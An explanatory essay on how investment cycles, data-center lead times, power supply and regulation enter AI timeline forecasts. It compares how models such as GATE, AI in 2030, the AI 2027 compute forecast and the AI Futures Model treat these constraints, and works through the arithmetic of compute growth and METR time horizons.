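# Investment Cycles, Power Permits and Regulation as Constraints in AI Timeline Forecasts

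## How a forecast gets from money and permits to a date

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. A forecaster might, for example, give even odds that by 2030 an AI system can finish a month-long programming project on its own, and a one-in-ten chance that this takes until after 2040. Most such forecasts rely on the growth of compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. That growth has been fast and fairly steady for more than a decade, so forecasters often extrapolate it to estimate a date. But companies have to pay for the machines and the buildings that house them, and get permission to connect them to power, so a reluctant lender or a slow utility can delay them. How far a delay moves the forecast date depends on where it occurs in a chain that runs from investment to capability and back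 to investment.

### The chain

A forecast starts with capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected 2026 AI capex of the hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at nearly $700 billion. Part of that money goes to leases on future data centers, power contracts and upkeep, so not all of it buys new computing this year. Total AI capex across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

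Lead time is the time between the decision to build computing capacity and its use, and it is longer for larger projects. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent a few hundred or a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data center typically takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. The compute available in the next year or two therefore mostly reflects decisions that companies have already made, and a collapse in investment today would mostly affect the forecast for later years.

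Whatever companies finish building adds to the compute stock, all the AI hardware installed at a given time. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip used here as the unit of measure. Probably only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because chips take three to six months after sale to start working in a data center.

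Companies then divide the stock among three uses: training new models, running experiments, and serving users (inference). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, research had taken much more, about $5 billion against roughly $2 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data, and unreleased models. A company short of compute can therefore keep its big training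 run on schedule for a while by cutting experiments, but it will later lack the ideas those experiments would have produced.

Those ideas matter because capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, the same machines provide three times the effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of two to six times a year for such gains. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a shortage of compute can slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link formally.

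Many forecasts measure AI capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then fits a curve for how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, though it is often misread as how long the system works. The system is usually several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a freelancer than for an experienced employee.

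Better models earn more revenue, which supports more investment. This cycle can move quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company used its new means to sign deals for more compute. But the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, substantially more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The investment therefore depends on expected revenue, and expectations can change while the models are still improving. Bengio and colleagues write that if the investments fail to generate revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and progress would then depend more on algorithms.

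The binding constraint is the one input that limits output at a given time, so more of the others would not help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in AI chip output in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Extra processors would have gone unused for lack of memory. The same applies to laws and permits. If a site needs three years for its grid connection and two for its chips, a rule that delays the chips by six months does not delay the site. A forecaster who adds up every delay in the news will therefore get a date that is much too late.

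A software intelligence explosion could bypass this chain. AI systems would improve AI algorithms, the resulting better systems would improve them faster still, and progress would accelerate without extra hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the main objection, that algorithm research itself needs heavy computing, is unconvincing. If the paper is right, money and permits matter a great deal until the explosion starts and much less afterwards.

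### Why forecasters count in multiples

Compute tends to grow by a constant multiple each year, because success with existing machines funds new ones. A stock that triples every year goes 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, and on an ordinary graph the last value dwarfs the earlier ones. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, the same numbers form a straight line that climbs 0.48 of a step a year. Forecasters can then find a date by dividing the number of steps to a target by the yearly climb. A thousandfold increase is three steps, so it takes 3 divided by 0.48, or about 6.3 years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is close to the rate in this example.

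Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so a forecaster can see how much each source contributes to growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 of a tenfold step. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, or 0.17 of a step. The other 0.23 must come from spending, which would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year. That fits the 70% annual rise in hyperscaler capex that Epoch AI reports, though hyperscalers buy other things besides chips. More than half of the growth in new compute therefore comes from investors spending more on the build-out each year.

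Published growth rates for AI compute can seem to conflict. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, and the world's stock grew about threefold in 2025. These rates can all hold for a while because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's compute and can give more of their share to training. This cannot go on for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples, hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry does. A forecast that extends the fivefold trend into the mid-2030s therefore assumes that factories and power plants can be built fast enough to sustain it.

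### Level, growth rate and stoppage

A constraint can lower the level of compute once without changing its growth rate, roughly as a law that doubled the cost of computing overnight would. It can also lower the growth rate, as when investors raise their spending more cautiously each year, or stop growth for a time, as a moratorium on new data centers might. These effects change the forecast date in very different ways. The table starts from a stock of compute that triples every year and shows how many years it needs to reach a given multiple of its starting size.

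| Target | No constraint | Stock halved once | No growth for one year | Growth cut from 3x to 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

Losing half the stock delays every target by under eight months. The one-year stop delays every target by a year, or less if builders catch up afterwards. The delay from slower growth depends on how much more compute the target needs. Each tenfold increase takes 3.3 years instead of 2.1, so the delay is 1.2 years for a tenfold increase, 2.5 for a hundredfold and 3.7 for a thousandfold, and it keeps widening for as long as growth stays slow. Two forecasters can therefore agree completely about the economics and still disagree about how much a slowdown matters, because one thinks the capability needs ten times today's compute and the other thinks it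 needs a thousand times.

Growth may slow more than the table suggests as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. If the recent trend continued, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

If companies hold their capex flat, the stock of compute keeps growing, but its growth rate falls fairly gradually. This is because capex pays for additions to the stock, and those additions continue. Suppose the stock has just tripled from 1 to 3, so that year's purchases added 2. A year later, the same money buys 1.49 times as much performance, so it adds about 3 and doubles the stock to 6. The stock then grows 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the next two years, and annual growth keeps drifting down towards 1.49-fold (ignoring chips that wear out).

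### Four ways to treat a constraint

The least visible method is to extend a trend that already reflects the constraint. Compute grew despite chip shortages, permit queues and difficult funding rounds, so a forecaster who extends the trend has already allowed for problems of similar size. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* recommends this as the baseline, and extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. But since 2010 AI investment has not collapsed and no law has capped compute, so the trend can't be used to estimate the odds of either. Epoch AI lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

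A forecaster can instead model the constraint as a numerical variable, as in the lead-time estimate above. The great advantage is that a skeptic can change the number and see how the date moves, and Epoch AI concedes that the lengthening might be as little as four months per tenfold increase. But someone has to supply the number, often from a handful of construction projects, and a smooth variable represents sudden events like a crash poorly.

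Some forecasters account for sudden events by multiplying their estimate by the probability of avoiding them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats war, pandemic and depression as one factor in a long product of probabilities. It argues that a once-a-century event has about a 20% chance of happening within 20 years, and that there is about a 63% chance of at least one of five such events happening in that time. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also assumes that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive in the last few years before the deadline, so even a short delay would make it late. If a forecaster expects the same capability in 2032, a depression that delays it by three years would still leave it well ahead of 2043. The method also doesn't estimate how far past the deadline a delayed arrival would be.

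The last option is to leave the constraint out and make the forecast conditional on a stated assumption. Epoch AI does this too, in the same report that recommends the trend, where it says compute can stay on its path to 2030 "as long as investment keeps growing." This is honest, and often sensible for a forecaster who knows more about chips than about credit markets, but it causes problems when other people repeat the date without the condition.

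The conditional forecast can be turned back into an ordinary one with a little arithmetic:

P(by the date) = P(condition holds) × P(by the date if it holds) + P(condition fails) × P(by the date if it fails)

The same beliefs about AI and investors can produce three different headline forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that investment keeps growing, a 60% chance of some capability by 2032 if it does, and a 30% chance if it does not. The overall forecast is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%. Quoting only the forecast that assumes continued growth gives 60%. Multiplying that 60% by the 80% chance of growth gives 48%, but this leaves out the chance that the capability arrives by 2032 even if investment stops growing.

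## What the main timeline models assume about money, construction and law

Any timeline model based on compute needs an estimate of how much compute companies will have in each future year. Older models derive it from a spending path that the forecaster chooses. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much a single planner for the world economy ought to spend, while other recent forecasts extend measured trends or estimate compute from the chip supply chain. The method determines whether investment can ever fall in the model and whether a slow utility or a new law can cause delays.

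### Spending paths set by the forecaster

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 1988 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that human-level AI would arrive by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. Moravec based both dates on the computing power of the human brain, so the 20-year gap is due to how much the machine's owner can spend.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors made the budget an explicit part of the forecast. She estimated how much compute it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain, projected how far better algorithms would reduce that amount, and estimated when somebody could afford it. For the last step, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise to a ceiling set as a share of GDP. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was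 2050.

A ceiling of this kind has no effect until spending reaches it, but then slows compute growth sharply. Suppose spending doubles every year while chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar. Compute then grows about threefold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes 4.2 years. At the ceiling, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year, and the next hundredfold increase takes almost 11 years. Two forecasters who agree on everything else can therefore differ by a decade if one thinks the capability needs more compute than spending can buy before it reaches the ceiling.

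It is also hard to say how close the world is to such a ceiling, because the answer depends on which cost is counted. Epoch AI calculates that on current trends the hardware for training a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. But the same hardware trains many models, so each model's share would be only billions of dollars. Spending would therefore reach a ceiling of 1% of US GDP around 2030 if the ceiling applied to the hardware, and much later if it applied to one training run.

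A spending path is appealing because anyone who disagrees with it can replace it. Epoch AI compares its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* to Cotra's work, and the model makes investment one of four components that users can adjust. But a path that rises to a ceiling leaves out any fall in spending, and users can represent a grid queue or a law only by lowering the spending.

In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), AI gradually takes over the tasks that make up software and hardware research. A central parameter is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of those tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. As AI automates more of the tasks, research speeds up, producing better algorithms and more effective compute. Investment also speeds up once companies and governments notice what AI is worth. This is closer to how a boom works than a fixed investment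 path is, but the model leaves out the possibility that investors later decide they overpaid.

With Davidson's settings, the model forecast AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. The AI Futures Project writes that both compute and algorithms have since improved faster than expected, and that newer data move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's compute assumptions were too low, which is a reason not to add every conceivable obstacle to a model. But this evidence comes from a single boom, and the same model could still overestimate compute in a bust.

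### Spending chosen by a planner

Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which a "social planner", rather than investors, divides the world's output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner maximizes people's consumption over all future years, giving later years less weight, and knows in advance how much work each amount of effective compute will automate. Automation raises output, and the planner can reinvest part of the gain.

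Construction enters this model as a price. A small buyer pays the market price for chips, but a planner who expands the world's stock quickly pays a premium:

cost ÷ market price = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)

Here x is the yearly purchase as a multiple of the existing stock, a determines how soon the premium starts to matter, and χ determines how steeply it rises. The paper considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, chosen for illustration, buying half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the market price, buying as much as the whole stock costs 2.3 times, and buying ten times the stock costs 44 times the market price.

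In GATE, expansion gets very expensive but is never impossible. The paper justifies the extra cost partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years that a chip factory takes to go from construction to production, though Epoch AI's work on lead times gives four to five years for a cutting-edge factory. GATE represents this delay as a higher price, so its planner can get chips sooner by paying more, whereas a real buyer can't get chips this year at any price from a factory that opens in 2030.

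The model's best-known result is the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025, which Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* as $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Actual AI capex in 2026 is approaching $1 trillion. The model's launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gave a slightly lower figure of 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and listed it among the model's unrealistic predictions.

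The number rests on the value of automating work sooner. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI will eventually do all of that work, getting there a year earlier could be worth tens of trillions of dollars, which justifies spending a great deal on speed. GATE's planner also has advantages that no investor has. It counts every benefit to the economy, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for, and it knows that the automation will work. It also takes the money from current output, so it never has to persuade a lender, and the model does not produce an interest rate.

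Epoch AI built optional add-ons to make the model's results less extreme. One of them reduces the apparent returns to research spending, because a company that makes a discovery can't keep all the benefits. When Potlogea and Ho reduced these returns by a factor of ten, modeled investment in 2025 barely changed. They then also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still roughly 15 times the actual share.

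Potlogea and Ho suggest that nobody invests $25 trillion because investors may expect regulation or punitive taxes, because automating physical work may cost more than GATE allows, or because people tend to assume the future will look normal. They can't identify which explanation matters most. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence that GATE leaves out whatever actually determines investment. The default run also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

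If GATE is even roughly right about the value of full automation, something other than that value limits spending today, probably what investors believe, how much of the value companies can keep, and how fast suppliers can build. A forecaster therefore can't work out next year's investment from the eventual benefits of AI. Epoch AI has elsewhere described a more realistic investor, who prefers to expand compute tenfold, look at the returns, and then decide whether to expand tenfold again or stop, instead of paying for a thousandfold expansion at once.

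GATE's planner has very little reason to stop buying compute. By default it has perfect foresight, so results never fall short of its expectations. With the uncertainty add-on, it starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation and discards those that events contradict. But the paper still assumes that the true relationship leads to full automation, so new evidence always favors investment. In Potlogea and Ho's example, the planner's pessimism disappears as soon as AI automates more than 30% of tasks. The simulation therefore cannot produce a bust in which AI permanently falls short of what investors hoped. If the planner did stop buying, the compute stock would shrink quickly, losing around 30% a year to wear and obsolescence.

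GATE accounts for power only at the scale of the planet. It limits usable compute to 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on how much heat the Earth can get rid of. This corresponds to running chips of the highest theoretical efficiency on 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. The limit is more than 300 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 can perform, which is about 6 × 10^29 operations a year. GATE does not model local power constraints, such as a shortage of transformers in Virginia. Users can add laws to the model, in the form of a cap on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware.

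Even with all this spending, AGI doesn't arrive until 2034 under GATE's median settings, according to the AI Futures Project. The date also depends on how much compute full automation requires, which GATE estimates in much the same way as Cotra did. Epoch AI calls GATE's outputs conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and considers the model more useful for general patterns than for numbers. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as work still to do.

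### Trends and chip factories

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates from past trends. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and if that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Epoch AI examines whether investment, data, chips or electricity would make this growth infeasible and finds no clear obstacle before 2030.

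In Epoch AI's forecast, expected revenue drives investment. The leading AI companies' revenue had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to match the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI also points to the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers, which fit continued growth until at least 2028. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the years to 2028 than for the next two, when the forecast depends on decisions investors haven't made yet.

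Epoch AI says spending could fall because of weaker investor sentiment, tighter regulation, a wider economic downturn or war. It adds that if capabilities stall, companies might stop paying for ever larger training runs and concentrate on serving existing models more cheaply. Total capex could then hold up for a while even though training compute, the quantity the forecast depends on, had stopped growing. Epoch AI assigns no probability to any of these events, so they don't affect the projected numbers.

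Epoch AI checks whether there will be enough electricity for continued growth in training runs. The largest run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts (GW), more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI allows that growth in power use might stall in the low gigawatts, but thinks companies can split a run across several sites and add off-grid power from gas generators or solar panels with batteries. It expects the largest runs to reach at least several gigawatts.

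The compute used by leading training runs, like that used by companies, can't grow faster than the world's compute stock for long. One leading run used about 2.5% of the stock while it was under way, and Epoch AI expected the stock to grow 2.3-fold a year. If the compute used by leading runs grew four- to fivefold a year, a single run would take up the entire stock within five to seven years. Epoch AI's later, higher estimate of growth in the stock would lengthen that period.

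*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) bases its projections on chip manufacturing capacity. It was written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so world compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. The production figure depends on two manufacturing steps, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

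In the forecast, the leading AI company's share of the world's compute grows 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027. Multiplying this by the 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's compute gives the headline rate of 3.4-fold growth a year in the leading company's compute.

The company's share can't keep growing at the rate in that calculation for many years. Dean also expected growth in chip production to drop from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year after 2027, because AI chips would by then take up so much of the most advanced production lines. Combined with better chips, that gives about 1.7-fold a year. The growth of a leading company with a steady share would then fall towards half the headline rate of 3.4-fold, so a forecast that carries 3.4 into the 2030s is inconsistent with Dean's analysis.

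Money does not limit the growth of compute in Dean's forecast. He projects that the leading company's revenue will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, overtaking its compute costs in 2026. Worldwide spending on AI data centers rises every year, from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027. Dean expects Meta's AI revenue to lag behind its rivals', but he still projects that its compute will grow sevenfold in three years. He notes that his financial projections depend heavily on the rapid progress in the AI 2027 scenario. This makes the forecast partly circular, because much of the progress that generates the revenue is supposed to come from the compute that the revenue pays for.

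Dean calculates power demand from the forecast number of chips and the electricity they use, and gets about 60 GW worldwide by the end of 2027. About 50 GW of that would be in the United States, or some 3.5% of the country's projected generating capacity, but Dean doesn't examine whether utilities could connect that much demand in time. On law, Dean considers US export controls on chips for China and expects the government to enforce them poorly, so that China keeps about 12% of the world's compute.

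Dean's forecast has held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million were sold, though not all of those were running yet. Spending seems to be rising faster than he forecast. He projected $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027, and the industry is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The two totals may not cover quite the same things, however.

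Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on this work and cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. That is about a third of the total US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027. At that scale, it is no longer safe to assume that there will be enough power for the chips. Because of this borrowing, two compute forecasts may also agree only because they share a source.

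### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model. The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. The model estimates how much effective compute this requires, then simulates how long the leading company takes to reach that amount.

The model takes as given how much compute the leading company has in each year and how many people work on its AI research, and it calculates the rest. Human and AI coders run experiments, and the results improve the company's algorithms. Better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, makes each experiment more useful. The company needs compute to train models, run experiments and operate its AI coders, but in most simulations more than half of the progress towards AGI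 comes from software.

The AI Futures Project's December model represents the actions of investors, builders and utilities only through its compute series. The group sees a significant chance that growth will soon slow as companies reach limits in chip production, investment, hiring and energy. For this model it projected slower growth in both compute and staff than it had for AI 2027, which accounted for about one year of the delay in its forecast. A single series can represent a slowdown from any cause, but it doesn't show how much comes from cautious lenders and how much from a shortage of power plants, so someone who disagrees about one of them has no separate assumption to change.

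Investment doesn't respond to events inside the model either. Revenue appears in the model as a gauge of capability, not as a source of funding for chips. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two new ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, alongside METR's time horizons. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first reached the milestone, then convert that figure to a capability level. If revenue collapsed, the simulated company would keep receiving the same compute unless somebody entered a different series.

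The other new method, which the project prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The calculation leaves out compute and investment. It assumes that whatever has supported the recent trend, including hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, will continue to do so. The full model depends less on this assumption, because slower growth in its compute series also slows the growth of uplift.

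The August update also made all the project's forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", for example without a government stepping in to slow AI down. The project acknowledges that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had assumed the opposite. They chose the condition because they consider such a forecast more informative than one that includes guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

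Leaving out a possible slowdown is reasonable for forecasters who know more about AI research than about legislation. But it means the published medians are not estimates of when the milestones will actually happen, and accounting for any serious chance of a slowdown would move them later. It also makes the earlier forecasts harder to interpret, since individual forecasters may have been answering different questions.

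The exact scope of the condition is less clear. The project's example is government intervention, but a financial crash isn't a technical obstacle either, so the condition might exclude that too. However, the compute series already allows for limits on investment. Taken literally, "technically feasible" might require investment on the scale of GATE's $25 trillion, which the project surely doesn't intend. The most natural reading is that the dates allow for ordinary limits on money and construction but exclude deliberate efforts to slow AI down. It is unclear whether they also exclude an investment bust.

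The forecasters make further adjustments by hand. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly for "unknown unknowns". These might include an investment crash, but no one has quantified that possibility.

The compute and labor series were also out of date. Halstead writes in the August update that they are somewhat rough, that the project hadn't updated them since December 2025, and that he had since become more optimistic about AI capex. Higher capex would mean more compute and somewhat earlier dates. By then, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons were a revised version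 of METR's measurements, strong results from new AI systems, and a faster estimated doubling time for time horizons. None of the listed reasons concerned new information about compute, so the forecasts reflected months of new evidence about capabilities but not about investment.

The series may be too pessimistic in another way, because it doesn't allow for AI speeding up chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Halstead and Lifland both adjust for this by hand, though mainly for the period after the Automated Coder arrives, when the effect would be largest.

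The model can now represent regulation as a limit on compute. Since August the simulation has represented the leading company's training run explicitly, so the project can reduce the available compute and see how much this slows development. The project made this change for Plan A, its own policy proposal. The headline forecasts don't use the option to reduce compute.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the direction of human researchers, recommends that forecasters show how timelines change under different investment and policy scenarios. It also recommends that independent groups test compute-based models as critically as economists test macroeconomic projections. Separate series for money, construction and power would make such tests much easier.

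### The models and the four treatments

The table shows which of the four ways to treat a constraint are central to each model. It includes *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for comparison, because only that paper multiplies its forecast by the chance of avoiding a crash or a ban.

| Model | Extended trend | Numerical variable | Probability of avoiding it | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
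| Biological anchors (2020) | – | Spending path with a ceiling as a share of GDP | – | – |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | – | Investment that speeds up as people notice AI's value | – | – |
| Transformative AGI by 2043 (2023) | – | – | War, pandemic and depression | – |
| GATE (2025) | – | Premium for fast expansion, wear and obsolescence, heat limit; optional taxes and caps | – | All results depend on the chosen settings |
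| AI 2027 compute forecast (2025) | Chip performance | Packaging, memory and production lines; the leading company's share | – | Financial projections assume the scenario's rapid progress |
| AI in 2030 (2025) | Training compute, spending and power | – | – | Investment keeps growing |
| AI Futures Model (2025, updated 2026) | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | One compute series covering chips, money and energy; one labor series | – | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |

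## How slower compute growth delays capabilities

The AI Futures Model runs a full simulation to convert slower compute growth into later dates for AI capabilities. Whitfill and colleagues use a few lines of algebra to estimate the effect on one measure of capability, METR's time horizon. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's. Their model assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, and AI progress in 2026 has made that assumption less plausible.

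### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model starts by linking the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier for algorithms. F can be any smooth function. Let s be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Growth rates of quantities that multiply each other add up, so if training compute grows at rate g_C and algorithms at rate g_A, the horizon grows at

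g_Y = s × (g_C + g_A)

These are logarithmic growth rates. Halving a fourfold yearly increase therefore means a twofold increase, because two twofold years make one fourfold year.

The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation at all. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

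g_A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Companies run more experiments every year, which raises this growth rate, while the easy ideas run out, which lowers it. If algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows down. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate settles where the two effects cancel, at β × g_A = λ × g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

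Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate g. Substituting this into the equation for the horizon gives

g_Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon's growth rate, g_Y, is proportional to compute growth, g, as long as their ratio, s, doesn't change. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. If g_Y and g were both constant, s was constant too. The function F that relates effective compute to the horizon is then a power law, so every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

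The paper estimates s at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together they imply that the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's data, the horizon and compute have grown at nearly the same rate, which is a decent match given that the estimate of s comes from other companies' models.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

To test whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes, trained with nearly identical methods but different amounts of compute. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope fitted to 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

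The line flattens somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the biggest had too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949.

They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the flattening remains. They also inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The check also tests only half of the model. Algorithms are fixed within each family, so the check provides no evidence on whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more controversial assumption.

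Letting s fall as compute grows improves the paper's fit to 0.972 and lengthens the delay to a one-week horizon in its main forecast from two years to seven. Each doubling of the horizon then takes more compute than the last, so slower compute growth causes a longer delay.

The estimate of s also implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to earlier estimates, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

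### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news outlet The Information. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this scenario, AI systems can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They describe the scenario as primarily illustrative.

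A slowdown in compute growth delays only the milestones that come after it begins, and it delays the more distant ones longer. If compute growth halves, each remaining doubling takes twice as long, so the delay is the number of remaining doublings times the normal doubling time. With seven-month doublings, a capability one doubling past the slowdown arrives seven months late, and one five doublings past it arrives almost three years late.

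Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, a system needs another 2.3 doublings to complete the same task 80% of the time, and those doublings come at the slow pace. But some of this gap may come from METR's choice of curve. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, the gap would shrink by about 1.6 doublings, which would remove much of the extra delay.

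### The same calculation in November 2026

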